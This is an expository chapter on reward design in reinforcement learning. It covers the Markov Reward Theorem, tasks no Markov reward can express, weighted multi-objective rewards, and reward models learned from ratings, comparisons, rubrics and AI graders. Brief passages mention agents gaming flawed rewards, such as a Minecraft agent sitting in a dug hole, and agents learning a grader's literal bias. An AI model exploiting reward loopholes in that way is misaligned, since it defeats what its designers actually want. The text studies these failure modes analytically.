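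The Markov Reward Theorem is that a designer's preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ for every step such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $u$ is a score of the earlier kind that gives 0 to the empty history. Getting from the conditions to this formula takes only a few lines. Put a history $h$ in place of $A$ and the empty history in place of $B$, take the score of both sides, and multiply by $1 + \gamma(t)$:

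$$u(t \cdot h) + \gamma(t) \times 0 = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The reward $r(t)$ is $u(t)$, the score of a history containing only that step. Bowling and colleagues have written the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

For a history of three steps, the formula gives

$$u(t_1 t_2 t_3) = r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3)$$

This is the familiar discounted return, except that the discount can vary from step to step. If the designer has definite preferences about delays like the day in camp, those preferences determine the discount.

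So far, the preferences could be the agent's own. Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to the usual case, in which designer and agent are different parties. The designer has her own observations, which may include things the agent can't see, such as the view from a camera above a bat colony. The five conditions apply to her preferences over histories of her own observations. She works out each reward from these observations, discounts it, and sends the agent a single number. The agent can therefore learn to protect the bats without ever seeing one, but the reward can depend only on what the designer observes.

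### Counting rooms

Suppose a designer wants an agent to explore two rooms, $A$ and $B$, and values each distinct room it visits. Visiting $B$ is worth 1. Visiting $B$ twice is still worth 1, and visiting $B$ and then $A$ is worth 2:

$$u(B) = 1, \qquad u(BB) = 1, \qquad u(BA) = 2$$

It is hard to think of a simpler exploration mission, and no Markov reward can express it. By the theorem's formula, $r(B) = u(B) = 1$. The second value then gives

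$$u(BB) = r(B) + \gamma(B)\,u(B) = 1 + \gamma(B) = 1$$

so $\gamma(B)$ must be 0. But in that case nothing that happens after a visit to $B$ counts, and

$$u(BA) = r(B) + 0 \times u(A) = 1$$

which contradicts $u(BA) = 2$. Choosing different numbers wouldn't help. At the start the designer likes the two rooms equally, but after a visit to $B$ she prefers $A$, so she can't ignore the past when she compares futures.

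The designer can fix this by adding the set of rooms already visited to each observation. Entering $B$ then earns 1 if no rooms have been visited and 0 if $B$ has, while entering $A$ earns 1 if only $B$ has been visited. Without discounting, $BB$ totals 1 and $BA$ totals 2, as the designer wanted. The reward still depends only on the latest step, because that step now includes the rooms visited earlier.

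Remembering the list takes only one yes or no per room, but the number of possible lists doubles with every added room. Ten rooms have 1,024 possible lists and thirty rooms have more than a billion. An agent that learned each case separately would have to learn what to do in every room with every list. In practice, a neural network can treat similar lists alike, which helps a great deal but is not guaranteed to work. Remembering the full history would be far worse, since twenty moves among ten rooms can produce $10^{20}$ different sequences. It is therefore better to remember only what the designer's liking depends on. In an unexplored cave, nobody knows how many rooms the list will need, and rewards for novelty serve as a rough substitute for the list.

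The designer could also keep the list herself and use it to reward the agent. The rewards would then be correct, but an agent that saw only the current room would sometimes receive 1 and sometimes 0 in the same room, for no reason it could see.

Risk aversion causes similar trouble. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by luck and then chooses between receiving 0 and 1. A designer who strongly dislikes variation in the total wants the agent to choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1. No Markov reward can express this unless the observation includes the earlier result. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, for discounts of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories the same way, their returns differ only by a shift and a change of scale. A designer whose reward makes the agent too willing to gamble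 therefore can't fix the problem by rescaling the returns nonlinearly while keeping the same ranking, as she could with sums of money.

### Tasks without a Markov reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer called Alice who wants an agent called Bob to do something in an environment she knows completely. Alice can define the task by naming a set of acceptable policies, ranking policies, or ranking histories of a fixed length, for instance by favouring those that reach a goal safely within thirty steps. A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all share the highest value and every other policy has a lower one. A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

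For all three kinds of task, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. Their main example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. A robot might pass through two chambers and have to photograph one and take a rock sample in the other, either way round. Let $p_1$ and $s_1$ be the rewards for photographing and sampling in the first chamber, and $p_2$ and $s_2$ the rewards in the second. Whatever these numbers are,

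$$(p_1 + \gamma s_2) + (s_1 + \gamma p_2) = (p_1 + \gamma p_2) + (s_1 + \gamma s_2)$$

The left side is the total value of the two acceptable policies, and the right side is the total value of the two unacceptable ones. These totals are equal, so the acceptable policies can't both have higher values than the unacceptable ones.

A DeepMind article (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which an agent must go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the agent was already going, which its position doesn't reveal.

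*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that adding a small memory to a reward function, which makes it a reward machine, also lets it express the ranking in the two-action example. Other ways of specifying goals have gaps too. The paper gives a ranking that Markov rewards can express but temporal logic (a formal language for statements such as "eventually reach the exit") can't.

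Abel and colleagues devised an efficient procedure that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. To see how common such failures are, they ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these tasks had no Markov reward. The share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, and it was higher under the looser version. Failures therefore aren't confined to specially built examples. But the results are weak evidence of how often real missions fail, because a random collection of policies is an unusual task, and the behaviours a real designer finds acceptable often have much in common.

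When a suitable reward exists, it can work better than an obvious one. Abel and colleagues tested the procedure on a small slippery grid with a goal and a fire, where Alice accepted only two extremely cautious policies. The agent soon learned one of them from the constructed reward, but the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour.

The procedure requires a full description of the environment, which is a serious limitation for exploration. Abel and colleagues prove that the same task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent instructed always to remain *able* to return to the start, whether or not it ever does. For an agent exploring caves, an ordinary reward can express this instruction in any one cave by penalising every place with no way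 back. But the designer needs a map of the cave to list those places, and no single reward works for every cave.

All this would matter less if the designer could name the best policy. Skalse and Abate show that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. But in an open-ended mission, the designer cannot name the best policy. The agent will be using imperfect policies, so the reward has to rank those correctly.

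### Goods that resist comparison

Completeness is hardest to defend for well-being. Abel and colleagues, in *Three Dogmas*, quote Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as length or mass. Similarly, a year spent looking after a parent and a year spent travelling are each better in some respects, and a person may have no view about which is better overall.

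Someone who is indifferent between the two years would be swayed by any small improvement to one of them, such as an extra week of travel. If the extra week doesn't settle the matter for her, she isn't indifferent, and giving both years a 7 misrepresents her view. An evaluator who then scores the longer trip 7.1 has invented a preference, and an agent that maximises the score will steer her towards travelling because of that 0.1 difference. The economist Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without completeness in 1962, but a single reward of the usual kind requires completeness.

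Fairness can also be a reason to violate independence. A parent with one concert ticket and two children may think it equally good to give it to either child, yet prefer to toss a coin. Under independence, the toss can't be better than both of its possible outcomes. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) partly addresses this by limiting independence to chance events in the environment, so that an agent may value randomness in its own choices. Another solution is to treat "won the ticket in a fair toss" and "got the ticket because a parent said so" as different outcomes, but this requires a more detailed history.

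Continuity probably holds up better than people admit. Most parents would say that no pleasure is worth any risk to a child's life, but they would also accept the small risk of driving the child to a restaurant.

The fifth condition fails for well-being for the same reason as in the rooms. A person who likes the sea and the mountains equally may want the mountains this year because she went to the sea last year, and a hard year may mean something different to her if it led to a better decade. People also tend to judge a past episode by its most intense moment and its end, which isn't a sum over its parts. In principle the designer can again add the relevant past to the observation, but nobody knows which parts of a life are relevant, whereas this was obvious for the rooms. The safest choice is therefore to include the whole biography.

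Bowling and colleagues discuss evidence that people's choices are often inconsistent. They reply that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so people who choose badly may still have goals that meet the conditions. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it is less help to a designer who learns those goals from people's ratings, because people may also rate inconsistently.

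### One number or several

A designer who can't settle on one score for an expedition might give two, one for discovery and one for care of the bats. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue in *Reward is enough* (2021) that a single reward suffices, partly because it can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that a weighted sum can miss the compromise the designer wants.

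Suppose three plans score as follows, with a weight of $w$ on discovery and $1-w$ on care:

| Plan | Discovery | Care | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 0 | $10w$ |
| Timid | 0 | 10 | $10(1-w)$ |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A designer who wants neither goal to go badly would pick the balanced plan. No weighting gives that plan the highest score, because at least one of $10w$ and $10(1-w)$ is always 5 or more.

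Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if a rule ranks policies by their average returns on several rewards, a single Markov reward over the same states can express the rule only if it amounts to a weighted sum of those returns. A single reward can therefore give the conservationist 60% of the weight and the geologist 40%, but it can't in general express a rule to make the less satisfied of the two as satisfied as possible. It also can't express a strict order of priorities or, except in trivial cases, a rule to maximise one return once another has reached a threshold. Skalse and Abate compare their result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which a group's utility must, under certain assumptions, be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

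There is a good defence of using a single number, but it depends on whether the designer cares about each expedition or about averages. If she cares about each expedition, she can score it at the end by the lower of its two marks. The three plans then get 0, 0 and 4, so the balanced one wins. This score is a single number and meets the first four conditions. It needs some memory to keep both running totals until the end, but the rooms needed memory too.

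Rules about averages are harder to defend. Suppose the designer wants to map as much cave as possible while disturbing no more than 10 bats on average. A careful plan maps 2 kilometres and disturbs no bats, while a bold one maps 4 kilometres and disturbs 20, so she prefers the careful plan. Then she learns of a 50% chance that a flood will close the cave before anybody goes in. The bold plan now disturbs 10 bats on average, which is within the limit, and maps an average of 2 kilometres to the careful plan's 1. The chance of a flood makes her switch to the bold plan, even though it doesn't affect which plan is better if the cave stays open.

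Bowling and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that such limits break independence. They add that the limits also break a weaker principle that is much harder to give up, namely that what an agent should do now doesn't depend on things that might have happened but didn't. If the cave is dry in the morning, the team will disturb 20 bats for certain, and its only justification is that there might have been a flood. A limit on each expedition doesn't have this flaw, and a large penalty for the eleventh bat comes close to expressing such a limit.

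This reply doesn't address Vamplew and colleagues' other arguments. An agent that has learned only from totals can't tell how much of a 7 came from discovery and how much from the bats. If the designer later decides that bats matter more, that agent has to learn again, whereas one that has kept the scores separate can combine them differently almost at once. The second agent can also explain which trade-off it made, and hand a decision back to people when it meets a trade-off it has never seen. Their example of an unfamiliar trade-off is a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory, whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production.

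These are good reasons to collect and store several scores, particularly for well-being, where people care about many things and change their minds about how much each one matters. But an agent still has to combine the scores when it acts, because it must choose one plan. Vamplew and colleagues' own scheme includes a rule for making that choice, which people can review and adjust after seeing the results.

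## How ratings and comparisons become a learned reward

Bowling and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a designer has a reward function if her preferences meet the five conditions, but it doesn't specify the function. She could measure it with gambles, one for every possible result, but that would take years. In practice she watches short stretches of the agent's behaviour and either rates each one or picks the better of two. A supervised-learning program then fits a reward model to her ratings or choices. The model is usually a neural network that takes in what the agent observed and did at one step and outputs a numerical reward for that step.

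### Round the loop

Training repeats five steps:

1. The agent acts for a while under its current policy, and a program cuts the recording into clips.
2. An evaluator rates some of the clips or compares them in pairs.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model until its rewards, added up over each clip, match the evaluator's answers as closely as possible.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to collect as much of the model's reward as possible.
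5. The new policy produces new behaviour, and the evaluator scores some of that too.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran these steps in parallel, so the reward model kept changing while the agent learned from it. Researchers had trained agents on human ratings before, but on much simpler tasks.

The reward model saves the evaluator's time. Without it, somebody would have to watch all of an agent's practice, which could take a thousand hours. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the evaluators saw less than 1% of what the agents did.

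The evaluator judges a clip as a whole, but the model has to give each step its own reward. This is the credit-assignment problem again, and having many clips helps. Suppose she likes a clip in which the agent crawls through a gap into a chamber, and dislikes one in which it crawls through a similar gap and turns back. Both clips contain the crawl, so the model can fit her answers only by giving more reward to entering the chamber or less to turning back.

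### Fitting a model to ratings

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model fits its data, and training makes it as small as possible. If the evaluator gives clip $i$ a rating of $y_i$, the simplest loss is the average squared error over all $N$ clips:

$$L(\hat r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(y_i - \sum_t \hat r(o_t^i, a_t^i)\Big)^2$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward model, and $o_t^i$ and $a_t^i$ are the agent's observation and action at step $t$ of the clip. If she rates two clips 7 and 4, and the model's rewards add up to 5 for each of them, the errors are 2 and −1 and the loss is $(4+1)/2 = 2.5$. To fit her ratings exactly, the model has to make going from 4 to 7 worth three times as much reward as going from 7 to 8, whether or not she meant that.

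White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat ratings as ordered classes instead, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Their method first rescales the predicted returns so that the lowest clip in the data has a return of 0 and the highest has 1. It then divides this range at boundaries $B_0 = 0 \le B_1 \le \dots \le B_n = 1$. The predicted probability that the evaluator puts a clip with rescaled return $\tilde R$ in class $i$ is

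$$Q(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R - B_i)(\tilde R - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j} e^{-k(\tilde R - B_j)(\tilde R - B_{j+1})}}$$

where $k$ is larger for an evaluator who rates more consistently. The product in the exponent is negative only when $\tilde R$ lies between the two boundaries of a class, so that class gets the highest probability. Suppose the boundaries are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, with $k = 10$, and a clip has a rescaled return of 0.8. The formula gives "good" a probability of 79%, "neutral" 20% and "bad" 1%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the rating she actually gave, which is about 0.23 if she says "good" and 4.6 if she says "bad".

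The boundaries depend on how harshly or leniently the evaluator rates the clips. If she rates 30 out of 100 clips as bad, the first boundary goes between the 30th and 31st lowest returns.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) object in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that this loss pushes clips with the same rating towards the same return. In the example, it pulls every "neutral" clip towards about 0.45, including one the evaluator nearly called good. They prove that her true reward function may therefore fail to minimise the loss.

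Their own method takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted return and compares the ranks with the ratings. If clips rated 0, 1 and 2 have predicted returns of 1.0, 4.5 and 3.2, their ranks are 0, 2 and 1, and the loss is

$$\frac{(0-0)^2 + (2-1)^2 + (1-2)^2}{3} \approx 0.67$$

Ranks jump in whole numbers, which gives a training program no slope to follow, so in practice the method uses a smoothed version of the ranking. In tests on simulated robots, it did as well as or better than earlier methods, with both simulated and human ratings.

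### Fitting a model to comparisons

An evaluator who compares two clips doesn't have to decide what a 7 means. The usual model of comparisons comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If the model's rewards add up to $R_1$ over the first clip and $R_2$ over the second, the predicted probability that the evaluator prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

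Only the difference between the two sums matters. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

| | First clip | Second clip | Predicted preference for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Every reward doubled | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 3 added at each of 25 steps | 77 | 76 | 73% |

The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the evaluator's choice. With the original rewards, it is 0.31 if she picks the first clip and 1.31 if she picks the second. If she sees many pairs like this one and picks the first clip 73% of the time, the average loss is 0.58. Doubling the rewards raises it to 0.67, because confident wrong predictions add so much to the loss. The size of the learned rewards therefore depends on how inconsistent the evaluator's choices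 are.

If she picked the first clip every time, there would be no best size for the difference in reward. The loss would fall from 0.31 to 0.13 to 0.02 as the difference went from 1 to 2 to 4, and would keep falling. Christiano and colleagues stop the rewards from growing without limit by penalising large values inside the network. They also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes answer even the most obvious comparisons carelessly. The predicted chance that someone picks a given clip then stays between 5% and 95%.

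Christiano and colleagues also let their evaluators call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say that they couldn't compare them. They left the pairs that evaluators couldn't compare out of the data. This seems sensible when someone can't compare a year spent looking after a parent with a year spent travelling, but the reward model still gives both years a number, based on whatever it learned from other comparisons, so it doesn't reproduce the incompleteness of the person's preferences.

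### What the answers leave undetermined

Many reward functions can fit the same answers equally well but lead to different behaviour. Adding 3 to the reward at every step made no difference in the table because both clips had 25 steps. But suppose an agent can choose between a short expedition of 10 steps, with a total reward of 5, and a long one of 30 steps, with a total of 4. It should choose the short one. If we add 0.1 per step, the totals become 6 and 7, so it will choose the long one. A designer who compares only clips of equal length can't determine which of these two reward functions matches what she wants.

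Christiano and colleagues shifted the model's rewards to average zero, a convention that didn't come from the evaluators. They also removed early endings from their tasks, such as stopping when a robot falls over, because an ending reveals information about the task. As a side effect, this removed the problem of the constant, since the agent could no longer change how many steps it got.

White and colleagues' rescaling gives the lowest clip 0 and the highest 1, whatever their original returns were. This discards both the constant and the scale, even though a rating such as "bad" is an absolute judgement. The ranking method determines even less about the reward. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the evaluator never makes a mistake and the model can represent her reward function, the functions with the lowest loss are exactly those that rank every clip above all clips with lower ratings.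 The loss therefore doesn't determine the order of clips with the same rating, or the size of the gap between "neutral" and "good".

Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is optimal, so the scale of the learned reward doesn't matter if it is the only reward. It does matter once the designer adds another, such as −3 for a flat battery. Whether the agent will run its battery down to reach a new chamber then depends on the learned reward's scale, which came from how consistently people compared clips.

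The Bradley–Terry model bases the difference in reward between two options on how reliably people agree, with one another and with themselves, about which is better. Suppose two cave maps are identical except for a spelling mistake in one title. Nearly everyone will pick the map without the mistake, so the estimated difference in reward is large. A map of a great chamber and a map of an underground lake might divide evaluators evenly, so the estimated difference is zero, even if half of them care passionately about chambers and the other half about lakes. Gambles measure how much someone cares. The designer would give up only a tiny chance of finding the chamber to correct the spelling, so gambles would assign the correction a small difference in reward. The two measures often agree, but the loss does not ensure that they do.

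The clips show only some of the ways an agent could behave, so a reward model has to extrapolate to behaviour unlike any the evaluator has seen. Short clips also omit history. A two-second clip of an agent entering a room doesn't show whether the agent was there an hour ago, so no number of such clips will teach the model to count distinct rooms. Christiano and colleagues gave their models only the latest observation, or the last four frames in video games. They note that a model with a memory could use the whole sequence, though the evaluator would need to see the whole sequence too.

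### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind first tried the method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent. Eight tasks involved simulated robots and seven were Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per pair.

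With 700 human comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real reward. Results on the Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than a standard agent trained on the real score, because people tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

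The more important tests had no reward function. The researchers wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which no one could demonstrate because no human has a body like that. They compared 900 pairs of clips in under an hour, and the robot learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time. They also trained a two-legged robot to run on one leg (800 comparisons), and a car in Enduro to stay level with the other cars instead of overtaking them (about 1,300).

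These missions were modest. A backflip is over quickly, so a short clip shows most of what the evaluator needs to see, and she can tell at once whether the robot landed upright. The results still support Leike and colleagues' assumption that judging can be much easier than doing, at least when the outcome is immediately visible.

Christiano and colleagues also got poor results when they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The clips all showed an untrained agent, so the reward model had learned only part of what makes play good, and the agent then maximised that part. On a fixed task, a designer can stop collecting comparisons once the agent's behaviour settles down, but on an open-ended mission it may never settle down, so she may have to keep collecting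 them.

Their attempts to ask better questions had less effect. They trained several reward models and asked evaluators about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. The method was still cheap, as they estimated that one Atari game took about $36 of human labour at the US minimum wage and $25 of computing.

### Finding a cave in Minecraft

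*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) set four tasks in the video game Minecraft that, unlike a backflip, take minutes and involve many decisions. Entrants had to train agents to find a cave, make a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, build an animal pen in a village, and build a house in the style of the village. The organisers described each task in a few sentences and provided recordings of people doing it, but no reward function.

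Writing a reward function would have been difficult even for the cave task, because the agent could break the rules by digging a hole and sitting in it, and the function would have to distinguish that hole from a cave. For the waterfall task, it would have to recognise a scenic picture. The organisers instead had people watch videos of two agents attempting the same task and decide which had done better. They turned these decisions into a ranking with TrueSkill, a rating system similar in principle to Elo that Microsoft developed to match players in online games.

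Entrants could use any method. In a retrospective on the 2021 contest, Shah and colleagues reported that the three winning teams used very different approaches, did about equally well overall and were good at different tasks. The organisers ran the contest again in 2022, when entrants could start from an OpenAI model trained on videos of people playing Minecraft. Human players still did much better than the best agents. Minecraft agents have improved since then, so these results are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

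The contests are useful mainly for showing that comparisons can rank agents on a mission with no reward function. But the comparisons were mostly used to judge finished agents, and much of the training relied on imitating people. A person can easily demonstrate how to find a cave in Minecraft, but not how to do a backflip on one leg or explore a real cave that nobody has entered.

### Ratings or comparisons?

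Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found people could compare clips far more consistently than score them. To test whether comparisons also have an advantage when consistency isn't an issue, they replaced the human evaluators with a program that knew the real reward. For the robots, learning from the program's comparisons worked much better than learning from its exact scores, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the scores were hard to predict. In the Atari games, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

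White and colleagues argue for ratings over comparisons. One comparison gives at most one bit of information, while a rating on a five-point scale can give up to about 2.3. An evaluator who compares two bad clips also can't say that both are bad. In their simulated tests, a walking robot learned better from ratings with five or six classes than from the same number of comparisons, even though each comparison involves two clips and each rating only one. With a four-legged robot, ratings also worked better than comparisons when there were two or three classes, but the results from ratings got worse with more classes. People who tried both methods found ratings less demanding and less frustrating.

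These findings don't conflict. An evaluator can find ratings easy to give and still give them inconsistently, and choosing between "bad" and "good" differs from scoring a two-second clip on a fine scale. Much of White and colleagues' evidence also comes from simulated, error-free ratings with evenly spaced boundaries. They suspect that this spacing caused the trouble with the four-legged robot.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, and trained reward models and agents on each in ten environments. Several kinds led to good reward models, and comparisons had no general advantage. Simulated feedback can show how well a method learns from each kind of feedback, but not how well people would give it.

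A compromise is to ask how strongly the evaluator prefers one clip to another. Kharyal and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which agents learned more from these graded comparisons than from plain ones.

Comparisons have no top mark, which is an advantage for an open-ended mission, though these experiments mostly don't test it. An evaluator who has already given the agent's best expeditions the highest rating, "very good", can't rate a better one any higher, but she can still say that she prefers it. Kharyal and colleagues' method addresses this limit on ratings by changing the classes during training. Early on, evaluators can use several classes to distinguish between bad clips. Later, the method merges these into a single class and adds new ones at the top as the agent improves. The drawback is that a "good" from the first week and a "good" from the tenth no longer mean the same thing,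 which can also happen unintentionally when people's standards shift.

### Rubrics and checklists

Companies train chatbots with the same loop, except that the reward model scores answers to requests instead of clips. It gives each answer a single number, so a designer who sees a low score can't tell whether the answer was wrong, rude or too long. Since 2025, many researchers have tried listing what a good answer should contain and having a language model check each point.

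Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each request its own rubric, meaning a list of criteria with weights. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Suppose someone asks how to sleep better. The rubric might give a weight of 3 to mentioning late coffee, 2 to asking about medication and 1 to keeping the answer under a page. A short answer that mentions late coffee but doesn't ask about medication gets $(3+1)/6 \approx 0.67$. In another version, the grading model reads the whole rubric and gives a single overall score.

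Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train models on questions in medicine and science. On HealthBench, a test made up of health conversations, their best method beat training on a grader's plain overall ratings by up to about 30% in relative terms. But HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which doctors wrote. The result is good evidence that training on rubrics helps a model satisfy other people's rubrics, and weaker evidence that it would help patients.

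*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) extracts a checklist from each instruction. A language model judges how well the answer satisfies each item, and small programs check items that can be verified in code, such as whether a required word appears. Of the several training methods compared, this was the only one that improved the model on all five benchmarks. The gains were moderate, at 6 percentage points on one test of following instructions and 3 points in win rate on a test of harder requests.

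Rubrics suit missions whose designer knows roughly what good work contains. A weighted sum of criteria can miss a balanced compromise, as Vamplew and colleagues described. An answer can also meet every criterion and still be poor advice, just as a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces can capture many and lose the game. For an open-ended mission, the bigger problem is that someone writes the criteria before seeing the behaviour. If the writer of a rubric for cave expeditions lists passages and chambers but doesn't think of lakes, the rubric gives no credit for discovering an underground lake.

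One remedy is to keep adding criteria to the list. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) have a language model compare answers from the model in training with answers from a reference model, and write new criteria based on the differences. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. The method uses comparisons again, this time to discover what matters, but the grader has to be able to recognise a good new kind of answer.

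### AI models as graders

In *LitBench*, Fein and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models judge creative writing. They collected pairs of stories from Reddit, where readers' votes show which story they preferred. The best ready-made grader in mid-2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the readers on 73% of about 2,500 pairs. Reward models trained on some 44,000 other pairs, including one that used the Bradley–Terry loss, reached 78%. For stories, then, training on many human judgements produced a better grader than general ability did, although both figures measure agreement with Reddit's readers, whose taste not everyone shares.

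Research proposals are harder to judge, because even experts often disagree about them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

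Before the discussions, the preferences implied by one researcher's scores matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. After the discussions, agreement reached 68% for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from those judgements alone, and kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs.

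The AI models they tested scored between about 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 did best, scoring 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even the best result is only just distinguishable from chance. Asking for ratings instead of comparisons made little difference. When Fable 5 rated one proposal at a time, its ratings matched the preference 58% of the time.

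Some of the errors were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals addressed the same research question, models also gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but this was tested on only 18 pairs.

Systematic errors are a particular problem for a reward. Five graders who are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes will be right 68% of the time by majority vote. But five copies of a model that all favour the more literal answer will mostly make the same mistakes, so voting helps less, and an agent trained on their judgments will learn to write literal answers.

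The comparison with people is less clear than the two headline figures make it look. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgements while the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion.

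Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, performed near chance at predicting these researchers' preferences. With 92 pairs, the benchmark is too small to rank the models reliably, but the results suggest that a model can be very good at other tasks without being good at this one.

The gap may not last. When the two proposals addressed different research questions, Fable 5 picked the preferred one 69% of the time, and Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with the researchers. The models may have scored low because they struggle to predict what a small group of people will like, or to judge work whose value nobody can check yet, so the low scores don't show that AI models lack research judgement in general.

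One *TASTE* researcher, replying to readers, is uncertain how well a grader trained on research that experiments can settle will judge research that experiments can't settle. The researcher doubts that training transfers very well even between two kinds of work that are hard to check, because if it did, models would probably be much stronger already.

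## How human feedback differs from a reward signal

Fitting a reward model to people's answers assumes that the answers come from a fixed reward function, apart from random errors. The most direct tests of this assumption are experiments in which people, usually called trainers, score an agent as it acts, usually by pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad. Trainers praise a step for where it leads, and they expect more from an agent that has been doing well. A fixed reward function scores only the step itself, by a standard that doesn't change as the agent improves, so an agent that treats a trainer's scores as ordinary rewards can learn something the trainer never wanted.

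### Predicting the trainer's score

A chess program that receives only the result of a game has to work out which of its moves mattered. A strong player watching the game can often tell at once that a move was bad, because she can see what it will lead to. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, used this observation to design an algorithm called TAMER. If the trainer has already considered an action's consequences, the agent can treat her score as a rating of the action itself, without adding up later scores.

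TAMER learns a model $\hat H(s,a)$ of the score the trainer would give for action $a$ in state $s$. Each new score moves the model's prediction towards it. The agent then simply takes the action with the highest predicted score:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s,a')$$

TAMER is reinforcement learning with a discount of 0. Suppose an agent reaches a fork, and the trainer knows that the left passage leads to a great chamber. An ordinary reward function might give 0 for turning left and 10 for entering the chamber several minutes later. The trainer gives +1 for turning left, and TAMER needs no other feedback to learn that choice.

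The agent doesn't have to try actions at random, because when the trainer punishes an action often enough, its predicted score falls below another's and the agent switches. Knox and Stone add that this isn't enough if there are actions the trainer doesn't know about or can't value.

Nine trainers, each with two practice runs, used live scores to teach TAMER agents to play the video game Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. The closest earlier method needed about 120 games to reach 50. Methods that learned from the game's own score did far better in the end, and one cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most of TAMER's trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further, so what they knew how to teach limited how well the agents played.

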